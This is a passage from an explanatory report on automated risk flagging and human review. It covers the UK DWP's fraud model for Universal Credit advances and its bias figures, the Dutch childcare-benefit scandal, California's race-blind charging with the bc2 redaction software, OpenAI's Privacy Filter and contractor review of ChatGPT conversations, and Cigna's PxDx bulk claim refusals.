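| Group | Compared with | Chance of a flag | Chance that staff refuse a flagged request | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.4 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
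| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11.3 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

The figure of 49 for the oldest group needs caution. People over 65 can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances, such as through a younger partner, and they made up 0.1% of the data.

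The department checks whether a group's two ratios point in the same direction. Claimants under 35 pass this test, because the model flags them more often and staff also refuse more of their flagged requests. The groups aged 45 and over fail it. The model was 2.8 times as likely to flag a claimant aged 55 to 65 as one aged 35 to 44, but staff refused the older group's flagged requests only 58% as often. The department concluded that the model was not working as well as expected for some ages and decided to retrain it.

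The results for nationality are harder to judge. Staff refused flagged requests from UK and non-UK nationals at about the same rate, so a flag was about equally reliable for both groups, which meets one common standard of fairness. But the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, and most flagged people may be honest. Because the refusal rates were similar, for every 1,000 requests from each group, about 2.3 times as many non-UK nationals were checked and found to be entitled to the money. The department counted this as an inconsistency and gave it as a second reason for retraining.

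The same-direction test can also miss problems. Couples pass it because both of their ratios are below 1. Yet the model flagged couples 83% as often as single people, while staff refused their flagged requests only 24% as often. This gap in reliability is wider than the one for 55- to 65-year-olds, which the department treated as a problem. Flagged claimants with an illness also had a low refusal rate, 0.55, close to the older group's 0.58.

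The department analysed age but no other characteristic protected by equality law. Too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional questions about matters such as ethnicity. The department states that nationality is not a protected characteristic, although the Equality Act 2010 defines race to include nationality.

The department considers the harm to honest claimants small. The median delay was one day for flagged requests that staff then approved, compared with none for requests that no fraud check picked out. But the median shows little about the slowest cases, and a week's wait would matter to someone who needs the loan for food. The figure also leaves out honest people whose requests staff refused.

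Trendall reported in April 2026 that an "effectiveness assessment" later in the year would include details of the retraining. The department's head wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about the assessment on 10 July, and the committee published the letter, DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), on 3 September.

### A refusal counts as fraud

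The 2025 assessment treats a referral as "correct" if an employee refused to pay the high-risk request. The department has no separate record of who was committing fraud, so if an employee wrongly refuses an honest person who then gives up, the refusal still appears in the statistics as fraud caught.

This weakens the comparison between groups. Suppose the model flags 1,000 requests from UK nationals, of which 200 are fraudulent, and 1,000 from non-UK nationals, of which 150 are fraudulent. Staff refuse all the fraudulent requests. They also refuse 50 honest requests from non-UK nationals because they find foreign documents harder to verify. They have refused 200 requests from each group, so the outcome ratio is 1.00 and the model seems equally accurate for both. Its flags were less accurate for non-UK nationals, but staff errors hid the difference.

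Hiding the score can't prevent this, because the reviewer's mistake doesn't depend on the score. As with the shop's decision log, a retrained model can also learn the error if the past outcomes in its training data include staff refusals. The department could estimate the size of the problem by giving a sample of refused requests to a second team that has more time and the power to ask claimants for further evidence.

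### Savings and criticism

The model has saved little money so far. Trendall quotes Peter Schofield, then head of the department, telling the committee that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refusals. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* estimates the savings at £4.4 million since May 2022. The department has not disclosed what the model cost to build and run. Schofield said the department's wider improvements had prevented much more fraud. The department estimates that between £0 and £60 million of the advances paid in 2024-25 went on fraud and error, a range too wide to show how much the model misses.

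The published figures do allow a rough calculation. According to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the model scores almost a million requests a year. Call that number N. Let R be the requests that staff refuse after a flag, F the flagged requests, and T the requests that staff would refuse if they read all N. The precision of the flags is R/F and their sensitivity is R/T, if refusals stand in for fraud. The department's comparison with random selection then means:

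(R/F) ÷ (T/N) = 2.9

Rearranging this gives:

precision × sensitivity = 2.9 × R/N

Schofield's figure implies about 2,300 refusals a year, so the right-hand side is about 0.7%. If staff refuse 20% of flagged requests, the model flags about 3% of the requests they would refuse. If they refuse 5%, it flags about 13%. At least one of these two percentages must be below roughly 8%. The estimate combines figures from slightly different periods, and other fraud checks may catch some of the requests that the model misses. Still, a model can be nearly three times as good as chance and miss most of the fraud, leaving other controls to catch it.

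Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall's publication that the small savings raise doubts about whether the tool is proportionate. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, wants the department to stop using any tool with unexplained bias. Amnesty International, in evidence that Trendall quotes, argued that the department may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination, because it lacks data on race and sex. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the Public Law Project obtained an internal analysis from before the 2025 assessment, which showed disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

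The department persuaded one watchdog, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens who live in Britain and closed its inquiry in August 2026. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA accepts, on the basis of classified information, that the model does not use nationality "or similar" as a risk factor. This is consistent with the ratio of 2.27, because a model can flag one group more often without receiving anyone's nationality if it uses other details of a claim that differ between UK and non-UK nationals, such as how long someone has had a British bank account. The IMA also concluded that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage. The published figures neither confirm nor refute that, because they combine all non-UK nationals.

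Outsiders can learn little about the model from official answers. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, how many referrals staff had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), contains none of those numbers, although the department holds at least some of them. The department answered that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", which can be accurate if a check on an advance is not a fraud investigation.

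The department is now testing another model, which selects existing Universal Credit claims for review. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, calculates that only 21% of these reviews find a payment error, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Better selection could spare many people a demanding check. The lab warns that earlier tools flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants too often. For disability, the 2025 figures on the advances model suggest the opposite, since it flagged people who had reported an illness about a third as often as others.

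### The Dutch childcare-benefit model

The Dutch tax authorities also used a model to choose which benefit cases their staff would read, with far worse results. The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so a family may have to return some of the money. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the "risk classification model" that the authorities introduced in 2013. The model scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate, and it adjusted itself as it learned from experience. It used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave higher scores to applicants without it.

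A high score sent the file to a civil servant for manual review. The civil servant had no information about why the score was high and no access to the details the model had used, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms*. The authorities suspended the family's payments as soon as the model selected the case, before anyone had examined it.

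Civil servants asked the parents for more evidence of their entitlement. When the parents asked which information was wrong or which document was missing, they often got no answer. The authorities refused to explain their decisions, and a reviewer who didn't know the reason for the score could not have explained the score anyway.

The reviewer could label a parent a fraudster however small the error. The authorities could reclaim everything a family had received, which could be tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature on a childcare contract. If a parent labelled a fraudster had received more than €10,000 a year or owed more than €3,000, the authorities assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent could not repay in instalments. Low-income families often owed the most because they had received the largest payments.

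Some families lost their homes, and others went bankrupt or broke up. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By June, 42,000 parents and carers had come forward as victims.

The missing explanations can't account for all of this. Amnesty attributes the scandal to several causes, including harsh laws and officials' failure to act on warnings. The tax authorities also had to recover enough money to cover their fraud detection costs, which gave them a motive to uphold accusations. A reviewer who knew why a file had scored high would still have had to follow the rule about missing signatures. But if the file had shown that a lack of Dutch citizenship had raised the score, some reviewers might have objected, and parents' lawyers would have had something to challenge.

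In May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026). Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) recommends that all states prohibit risk profiling in social security, policing and migration. Amnesty argues that governments train such models on records that reflect past discrimination, and that neither more data nor a human reviewer can fully correct for this. It also argues that nobody can reliably measure a person's risk of committing fraud, so the models predict a substitute for it. The British practice of counting refusals as fraud is an example.

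The British department replies that the alternatives are to let fraudsters take the money or to check everyone, which would burden every honest claimant. Random checks are a third option. If staff refuse one in five flagged requests, they now check about 11,500 a year to refuse 2,300. By the department's own ratio, they would have to check about 33,000 randomly selected requests to refuse as many, but a claimant's age or nationality would no longer affect the chance of a check. Whether that is worth some 22,000 extra checks a year is partly a moral question. But with a median delay of one day and a saving of under £2 million a year, the case for profiling requests for advances is weaker than the phrase "three times more effective" suggests.

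### Withholding the score, the flag or the reason

An organisation can withhold the score, the fact that software flagged the case, or the reason for the flag. The British department doesn't tell the employee that software flagged the case, so the employee doesn't know the score or the reason either. The Dutch reviewers knew that the model had rated a file as high-risk, but not why. They were in a worse position to judge the case than the British employees, even though they knew more about the software.

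The difference was in what each reviewer had to decide. A British employee has to decide whether a person is entitled to an advance, and can do so from the claim and supporting documents. A Dutch civil servant started from a suspicion that someone else had already formed and acted on, and had to rule out a problem that nobody had described before clearing the family. Finding nothing wrong was not enough, because the model might have detected something the reviewer had missed, while finding a trivial error seemed to confirm the score.

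Reviewers therefore lose very little when the score is withheld. A risk of 87% is not a fact about the claimant, and reviewers can't check it against any document. Seeing it can only push them towards refusal, through automation bias. Hiding the fact that a case was flagged protects them in the same way, but it is harder to do because people usually work out why a file has reached them. It works best when the queue contains many control referrals and cases from other sources.

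Unlike the score, the reason for a flag may contain evidence. Suppose the model flags a request because nine other claimants have given the same bank account. An employee who sees only this claimant's file will find nothing wrong with it. The department should note the shared account in the file so that the employee can check it and the claimant can explain it. All ten may, for example, live in a hostel that manages their money. The department can do this without revealing the score or mentioning the model. This kind of blinding hides the model's assessment but none of the facts of the case, unlike masking personal details.

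If a reviewer knows that a case was flagged, withholding the reason is the worst choice, because the reviewer would know that the case is under suspicion but not why. If the software can't provide reasons that a person can check, it should not show reviewers the flag.

Blinded reviewers also can't supervise the model. An employee might notice that many referrals concern people in their sixties, but wouldn't know whether the model, another check or chance was the cause. Somebody else has to examine the scores, inputs and outcomes together. In Britain the department does this itself and has published part of the results, but the model's architecture and the description of its development data are withheld from the register entry. The Dutch model had no effective supervision of this kind, and its reviewers couldn't provide it.

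### Experiments on showing AI advice

For *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) ran an online experiment in which participants judged whether factual statements were true, with or without seeing an AI's prediction. Participants gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The researchers concluded that the best policy was to let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones together with the prediction. Nearly all the benefit came from the automation, and showing people the prediction added almost nothing.

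This supports the British design in one respect. If seeing the prediction hardly improves people's decisions, hiding it does little harm and gives the department an unbiased comparison with its control referrals. The department also follows the first half of the recommended policy by automatically paying requests that no check has flagged.

Under the second half of the policy, people should see the prediction in uncertain cases, which goes against blinding. Flagged advances may well be uncertain cases, despite the label "high-risk". If staff refuse one in five of them, a flagged request is probably honest. An employee who reads "high risk" may expect fraud, while one who reads "staff approve four in five requests like this" will expect an honest claimant, even though the model output is the same. An organisation that shows a score should therefore express it as a tested frequency.

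The radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, by contrast, gave the software too much weight. The two results may be compatible, because the radiologists had learned to trust the product from a run of correct suggestions and were given a definite answer, while the fact-checkers were given a prediction with a level of confidence. Welfare staff could err in either direction, depending on how the department presented the advice and how often it had been right before. Neither experiment put anyone's rent at risk or had reviewers working for an employer that wanted to recover money.

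Both experiments varied what people saw of the AI's answer. The Dutch failure raises the different question of whether a reviewer who knows about a flag decides better if also told the reason for it. The department could test this on real requests by having staff record a first decision blind, then showing a randomly chosen half of them the facts behind the flag. Radiologists in the Swedish mammogram trial followed a similar order with the software's marks. Staff could change their decision before any money was paid, and the decision log would keep both versions. A second team could then check the changed decisions against fresh evidence to see whether seeing the facts had corrected more errors than it caused.

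## Removing personal details before review: criminal charges and ChatGPT transcripts

Prosecutors in California make charging decisions in two stages. They record a first decision after reading a police report with the names and racial details masked, then read the full file and decide again. The cases come from the police rather than from AI flags, but an organisation might use the same kind of redaction in a review queue, and researchers have measured how well it works.

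California masks the reports to keep racial bias out of the decision. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, masks users' conversations before outside contractors read them, to protect users' privacy. These aims require different redactions. The name of a neighbourhood with 20,000 residents can bias a prosecutor even though it doesn't identify the suspect, while a rare illness can reveal who a ChatGPT user is without hinting at their race. Masking for privacy also has to last longer, because a contractor who rates chatbot answers never needs to know the user's name, whereas a prosecutor will soon learn the suspect's.

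### How software masks a police report

The two-stage process has been compulsory since 1 January 2025, although prosecutors may exclude some types of crime. Under the California Department of Justice's *Race-Blind Charging Guidelines* (2024), the first version of the report must not contain anyone's name, stated race or ethnicity, or skin colour, whether they are a suspect, victim, witness or anyone else. The prosecutor uses this version only to decide whether the case should lead to any charge. The same prosecutor then reviews the unredacted report and all other evidence, and chooses the specific charges. If the two decisions differ, the prosecutor must record why.

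At least 29 of California's 58 county prosecutors use a free program, bc2, to mask personal details. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026), a paper by its developers, describes the program. It first converts the police file, which may include scanned or handwritten pages, into plain text. A language model then finds the passages that tell what happened and, in a second request, masks the details in them. If the text outside the masks differs too much from the original, the program rejects the result and tries again, because the model may have changed the facts.

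The program replaces each name with a label, such as "Victim 1", and uses the same label wherever that person appears, including in other documents about the incident. Blacking out every name would make many reports useless, because the prosecutor couldn't tell who attacked whom. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) gives an invented example in which Lucy Johnson reports that a Black man with brown hair and a black jacket assaulted her in Midtown. The masked version keeps the black jacket, which may be evidence, but replaces her name, the man's race and hair colour, and the neighbourhood with labels.

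That paper describes an older program from 2019, which relied on name recognition and fixed patterns. For instance, it counted "Main" as a street only if a house number came before it or a word like "road" came after it. Such rules need adjusting for each area, which would be impractical across California's 600 or so police agencies. A language model can usually use the rest of the sentence to distinguish the name "Will" from the verb.

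### Leaks and remaining clues

Walia and colleagues tested bc2 on 1,067 police reports from 88 places across the United States. After masking, 3.3% of the reports still contained at least one detail that California requires prosecutors to remove. This is a strict measure, because one missed name in a 10,000-word report counts as a failure. The researchers used a more powerful language model to look for missed details, then corrected its count using a sample that people had checked.

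The test also helped improve the program. An early version of bc2 missed some detail it should have masked in 30% of the reports, partly because it often overlooked police abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. The current version does so in 6.7%. This figure is higher than 3.3% because it also counts places, which bc2 tries to mask although the law doesn't require it. The researchers tested the current version on the same reports they had used to find and fix errors, so it may do somewhat worse on new ones. Prosecutors' offices reported incomplete masking in 0.7% of cases, but they can report only the leaks they notice.

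A report without leaks can still contain clues to race. To measure them, the researchers had a language model score each report for hints such as place names, clothing and cars, and used the scores to predict whether the arrested person was white. The table shows how often the predictions correctly identified the non-white suspect in a pair from the same county, one white and one non-white. Guessing would be right half the time.

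| Information available | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| The full report | 82% |
| What remains after the masking required by law | 70% |
| What remains after bc2's additional masking | 63% |
| The alleged offence and a few basic facts | 53% |

The additional masking covers places, hairstyles, and hair and eye colour. Predictions made after legally compliant masking are still better than those made from only the basic facts in the last row, and the additional masking removes about 43% of that advantage. Walia and colleagues suggest that California should require the additional masking. Their figures assume that masking works perfectly, because they removed whole categories of clues from the prediction instead of testing on reports with real leaks.

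In the 2021 study, a member of the research team read pairs of masked reports, exactly one of which involved a Black suspect, and correctly identified that report about 70% of the time. A program given only the alleged crime would have been right about 63% of the time, so the rest of the report helped the researcher only a little. But another program, given the masked reports and basic case details, was right 75% of the time. An experienced prosecutor might also notice clues that the researcher missed.

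Prosecutors also know their own county, so if most suspects there belong to one group, a prosecutor may picture every suspect whose details are masked as a member of it. Walia and colleagues warn that prosecutors could then treat everyone equally harshly, which would remove the disparity but make the decisions worse.

### Whether masking changes who gets charged

The 2021 study found no clear effect on charging. Prosecutors brought charges in 57% of the cases that had a masked first review and in 52% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as the type of crime and the suspect's record, the odds of a charge were 0.9 times as high with masking as without it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 1.4, so masking could have substantially lowered or raised the odds.

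The study's comparison was also not fully random, because a supervisor could reassign cases and prosecutors could skip the masked review. The office had shown little sign of racial bias in its earlier charging decisions, which left little for masking to correct. Before adjustment, prosecutors charged 68% of Hispanic suspects after a masked review and 51% without one, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

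Prosecutors reversed 144 of their 416 first decisions (35%) once they had the full file. They dropped 95 cases they had expected to charge, and brought charges in 49 they had expected to dismiss. The researchers suggest that prosecutors may have expected the full file to contain more incriminating evidence than it did, or judged people more harshly when they saw only labels. Some may also have chosen "charge" when in doubt, to avoid having to justify changing a dismissal to a charge later.

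So many reversals mean that the first decision only loosely constrains the final one, which the prosecutor makes knowing the suspect's race. The record of both decisions may therefore be as valuable as the masking. California counties must collect data on the reversals, including the suspects' race. If prosecutors dropped cases against white suspects more often after reading the full file, researchers could see the pattern and examine the reasons given. Differences in the evidence could also produce such a pattern, so it would justify a closer look but not prove bias.

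A much larger test should give a better answer. In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered a plan to randomly assign 49,000 cases at five sites to masked or ordinary review. They calculated that the trial would have an 81% chance of detecting the change if Black and Hispanic suspects' charging rate was 2.75 percentage points higher than that of other suspects and masking removed nine-tenths of the gap. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently ended, but gave no results.

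Yolo County, near Sacramento, has used masking since 2021. Its district attorney said a study of the county's data had found no statistically significant difference in charging by race (Poggio, 2025, *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif*). That finding doesn't show that masking helped, since there may have been no difference before masking began.

Masking also takes time. Prosecutors who use the software told its developers, anecdotally, that they spent about 20% longer on cases with a masked review. San Francisco estimated that it would need $1.4 million and about seven more employees. In August 2026 the Commission on State Mandates approved local agencies' claim for the cost of most of the new work, including the masking and the first review (*Race-Blind Charging*, 2026).

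Brendon Woods, the chief public defender of Alameda County, objected that the cases still come from heavily policed neighbourhoods where most residents are Black or brown. One of bc2's developers acknowledges that masking can't correct that because it begins after the arrest. Some public defenders want prosecutors to consider race as a reason for leniency, which a masked review rules out at the first stage.

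### The contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media published *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation based on leaked OpenAI documents and real ChatGPT conversations. It revealed that people read users' conversations to help improve OpenAI's models. According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors for this work. They read a conversation, summarise what the user wanted, and rate several possible answers from 1 to 7. OpenAI's aims include getting ChatGPT to flatter users less and use fewer emojis.

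This work is separate from safety review, in which people check whether a user may be planning to hurt someone. The contractors rate ChatGPT's replies, and the ratings have no direct consequences for the user. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* adds that the contractors point out obvious mistakes but don't otherwise check the replies for factual accuracy.

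The contractors don't see usernames, and software called Privacy Filter removes details such as names, addresses, email addresses and phone numbers before they receive a conversation. But they also get a "user memories summary", an overview of the person's earlier use of ChatGPT that can include personal circumstances and sometimes a location. If a summary described a cello teacher in a small town who is going through a divorce, a neighbour could probably identify the teacher without a name.

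OpenAI told 404 Media that the filter can miss identifying details that are unusual or that are personal only in context, especially in short conversations. Some users in the leaked conversations had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote secret. The setting that makes conversations eligible for this review is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro plans and off for business and education accounts. Switching it off doesn't exclude earlier conversations. An OpenAI help page mentioned human review for improving its models, and Tom's Hardware found that the notice was at least two years old. One of the contractors still thought that most users didn't know about the review.

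Other companies also have people read conversations. Anthropic told 404 Media that it does so for users who have turned on a setting to help improve its models. *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Meta contractors said they had seen users' phone numbers and email addresses, and that two had seen selfies people sent to the company's chatbot. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits what contractors see, although it allows access to some personal information in projects that tailor the chatbot to individual users.

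### How accurate the privacy filter is

In April 2026 OpenAI released a version of Privacy Filter that anyone can download. It labels each piece of a text as harmless or as part of one of eight kinds of identifier, such as a person's name, an account number or a password. It is small enough to run on a laptop, so an organisation can mask a text before sending it anywhere. The program bc2 sends unmasked reports to a larger model in a private cloud. This matters less for bc2 because it only has to hide race from the prosecutor.

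In OpenAI's main test, the filter caught 98% of the identifying text, and 94% of what it masked was identifying. The test used artificial documents and counted tokens, which are words or parts of words. A filter that masked "Maya" but left "Chen" would therefore get partial credit, even though many readers could still identify her.

The detailed documentation from OpenAI (2026) includes harder tests, also with artificial text.

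| Test | Identifying text caught |
|---|---|
| Main test, several languages | 98% |
| English sentence with a clue before the identifier, such as "my home landline number" | 86% |
| Same kind of sentence with the clue after the identifier | 71% |
| Identifier without any clue | 58% |
| Legal and medical questions | 80% |
| Text in Hausa, a West African language | 80% |
| Identifiers with unusual spacing | 63% |

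The filter was particularly weak on addresses, catching only 41% of the address text when a clue came first and 21% without one. It caught 92% of phone numbers after a clue but 32% without one. People often paste details into a chatbot without explaining what they are, so the results without clues may be relevant to real conversations. OpenAI also warns that the filter may miss uncommon names more often, which would give some groups of users less protection than others.

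OpenAI uses a version it has trained further for its own purposes, and that version may perform better. In the company's experiment with legal and medical questions, training on a tenth of the available examples raised the share of identifying text caught from 80% to 96%. The published figures are therefore only a rough guide to what the Project Lily contractors see.

### How small errors add up

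Even a filter that works as well as in the main test would leave personal details in many conversations. If it catches 98% of identifiers and its misses are independent, it would catch every identifier in about 82% of conversations that contain ten (0.98¹⁰). The other 18% would keep at least one. In general, under the same assumption, a filter that catches a share r of identifiers leaves at least one in a share 1 − rⁿ of texts that contain n of them.

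| Identifiers in the text | Filter catches 98% | Filter catches 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% leak | 0.1% leak |
| 10 | 18% leak | 1% leak |
| 50 | 64% leak | 5% leak |

Misses are often not independent. A filter that doesn't recognise an unusual surname may miss it every time it appears. If the filter catches either all ten identifiers in a conversation or none, only 2% of conversations leak, but each of those leaks everything. If it never misses more than one identifier in a conversation, 20% leak. The average is one missed identifier per five conversations however the misses are distributed, but the harm depends on which identifiers are missed together. A name, address and employer missed in the same conversation reveal much more than ten mentions of one surname, which reveal little more than a single mention.

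Walia and colleagues ran the public version of Privacy Filter on their police reports, and it left at least one name in 67% of them. This could be consistent with OpenAI's 98%. By the formula, a filter that catches 98% of names would leave at least one in two-thirds of reports if each report named people about 54 times, and a long police report could easily do that. The filter may also have kept some names because it is designed to leave public information in place. Still, bc2 left a name in only 2.1% of the same reports. OpenAI had not trained its filter specifically for police reports, and the comparison shows why an organisation should test a filter on its own files before relying on it.

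Using the same label for a person throughout a file makes each leak worse. If a file calls someone "Person 1" in 30 places and the filter misses her name once, next to a detail that the file elsewhere links to "Person 1", the reader can connect her name to all 30. OpenAI's published example avoids this by replacing both names in an email from Maya Chen to a colleague, Jordan, with the same "private person" label, but in a longer exchange a reviewer would soon lose track of who had said what. Numbered labels are usually worth the risk when the reviewer has to follow what each person did, but a contractor who only checks a reply for flattery can often manage without them.

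Masking also achieves little if the reviewer can easily open the original. The organisation should store the originals, and any list that matches labels to names, where reviewers can't reach them. A few employees may need access, for example to answer a complaint, and the system should log who opened which file, when and why. California's guidelines require safeguards against unauthorised access to the sensitive information but leave the details to each office.

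### When the masked detail decides the case

A filter can also remove evidence, as it did in the coat case when the online shop masked the whole postal receipt. Police have a similar problem when they receive a tip without the message that prompted it.

California's model redaction prevents the prosecutor from seeing whether a suspect's race matches the victim's description. In the original text, a robbery victim describes the attacker as a Black man in jean shorts and a red tank top, and police later detain a Black man in the same clothes. The redacted version masks the attacker's race but omits the detained man's race entirely. If the detained man had been white, the mismatch might have been the strongest reason not to charge him. Numbered labels, which the guidelines already suggest for skin colour, would preserve this information without revealing either man's race. "Race 1" in both places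 would show a match, and "race 1" followed by "race 2" would show a mismatch.

In OpenAI's example email, the filter also masks a product's launch date, although the date isn't personal information about Maya Chen. Without the date, a contractor can still judge the tone of ChatGPT's reply but can't check whether ChatGPT copied the date correctly.

Some cases don't suit masking. A prosecutor can't assess a suspected hate crime without knowing who belonged to which group. Photos and videos are hard to mask, so California prosecutors either leave them until the second stage or exclude the case from masked review if the images are essential.

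The usual remedy for too much masking is staged disclosure. The reviewer starts with the masked file and can request a missing detail if it matters to the decision. In the coat case, the reviewer would see a label such as "postal receipt: date and address masked", record a provisional decision, and ask for the date. The system would show the date but keep the address hidden, and the decision log would record the request, the reason and any change of decision. Sometimes the reviewer doesn't need the detail itself. To check whether a receipt belongs to an order, for example, the reviewer only needs to know whether the two addresses match.

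California's version reveals all the masked details at the second stage, without the prosecutor having to ask. This suits its aim of limiting racial bias, because the prosecutor has already recorded a first decision before learning the suspect's race. It would protect privacy poorly, since every reviewer would eventually see every name. To protect privacy, the organisation should release one detail at a time, and only to the person who needs it.

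Staged disclosure works only if reviewers ask for masked details. They can't request a receipt if they don't know it exists, which is another reason to use descriptive labels instead of deleting text. They may also skip the request when the queue is long, so the shop should make asking as quick as confirming the decision. The shop can use the log to improve the masking. If reviewers request the posting date in most disputes about late returns, the shop should show it from the start.

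## When doctors sign off insurance refusals in bulk

Reviewers can also miss unmasked evidence because they never open the file. In March 2023, ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, were refusing claims without opening patients' files. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna's doctors signed the refusals, but in batches, according to former employees.

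### How PxDx sorts claims

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It uses a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses for which Cigna considers each one appropriate. A claim has one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. If the list includes that pair, Cigna can pay automatically. If not, the software flags the claim for refusal and sends it to a medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for the company.

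Former employees told ProPublica that the directors saw no patient records. One of these doctors estimated that signing off 50 refusals took about 10 seconds. Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. The *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) is a court document in which Cigna and the patients suing it each summarise their case. In it, Cigna says the directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim" before they approve a refusal, but it doesn't mention the patient's medical record.

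A review of the patient's medical record can settle a disputed refusal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although a patient needs a test to document one. Seven months after the blood test, an independent doctor reviewed the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

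### An average of 1.2 seconds

According to internal records that ProPublica reviewed, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One director refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. If the doctors had spent five minutes on each claim, as the online shop's reviewers do, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for those two months.

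A director who glanced through a batch of 50 claims for one minute and then signed them all would average 1.2 seconds per claim, so the average doesn't show that a doctor looked at every claim for that long. Cigna calls the figure inaccurate in the scheduling report but doesn't give another. The published numbers also don't show how many flagged claims the directors decided to pay.

Bulk signing made it worthwhile for Cigna to refuse small claims. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, with a nurse and a doctor checking the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had paid many smaller bills. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. In an internal presentation, Cigna estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal, which is less than ordinary review would have cost.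 The estimate leaves out any loss to patients who needed the test and had to pay for it themselves, although Cigna acknowledged in the presentation that their costs could rise.

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that the system prevents unneeded or even harmful care and that manual review would add to the cost of medicine. Cigna says PxDx speeds up payment and never denies anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a company statement that most patients pay nothing extra after a refusal and that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". A doctor who signs a refusal without reading the record provides no check on the system, whether it uses machine learning or the much simpler method of matching codes against a list.

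### The lawsuits against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and a similar case is under way in Connecticut. Cigna's insurance plans promise that a medical director will decide whether care is medically necessary. Cigna argued that it keeps this promise because doctors are the ones who use PxDx to refuse claims. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He found that Cigna breaks the promise if an algorithm makes the decision and a medical director merely "pushes the button".

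This finding concerned what the promise means. That Cigna's doctors merely pushed a button remains an allegation, because at this stage the judge had to assume that most of the patients' factual allegations were true, including the 1.2-second figure. He dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits and removed three of the six plaintiffs from the rest of the case after Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not handled their insurance claims.

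By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask to represent other patients as a class. An earlier court order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth, an even larger insurer, faces a lawsuit over a tool that estimates how long patients will need care. The case concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses the tool, called nH Predict, to help manage the care of patients who move to a nursing facility to recover after a hospital stay.

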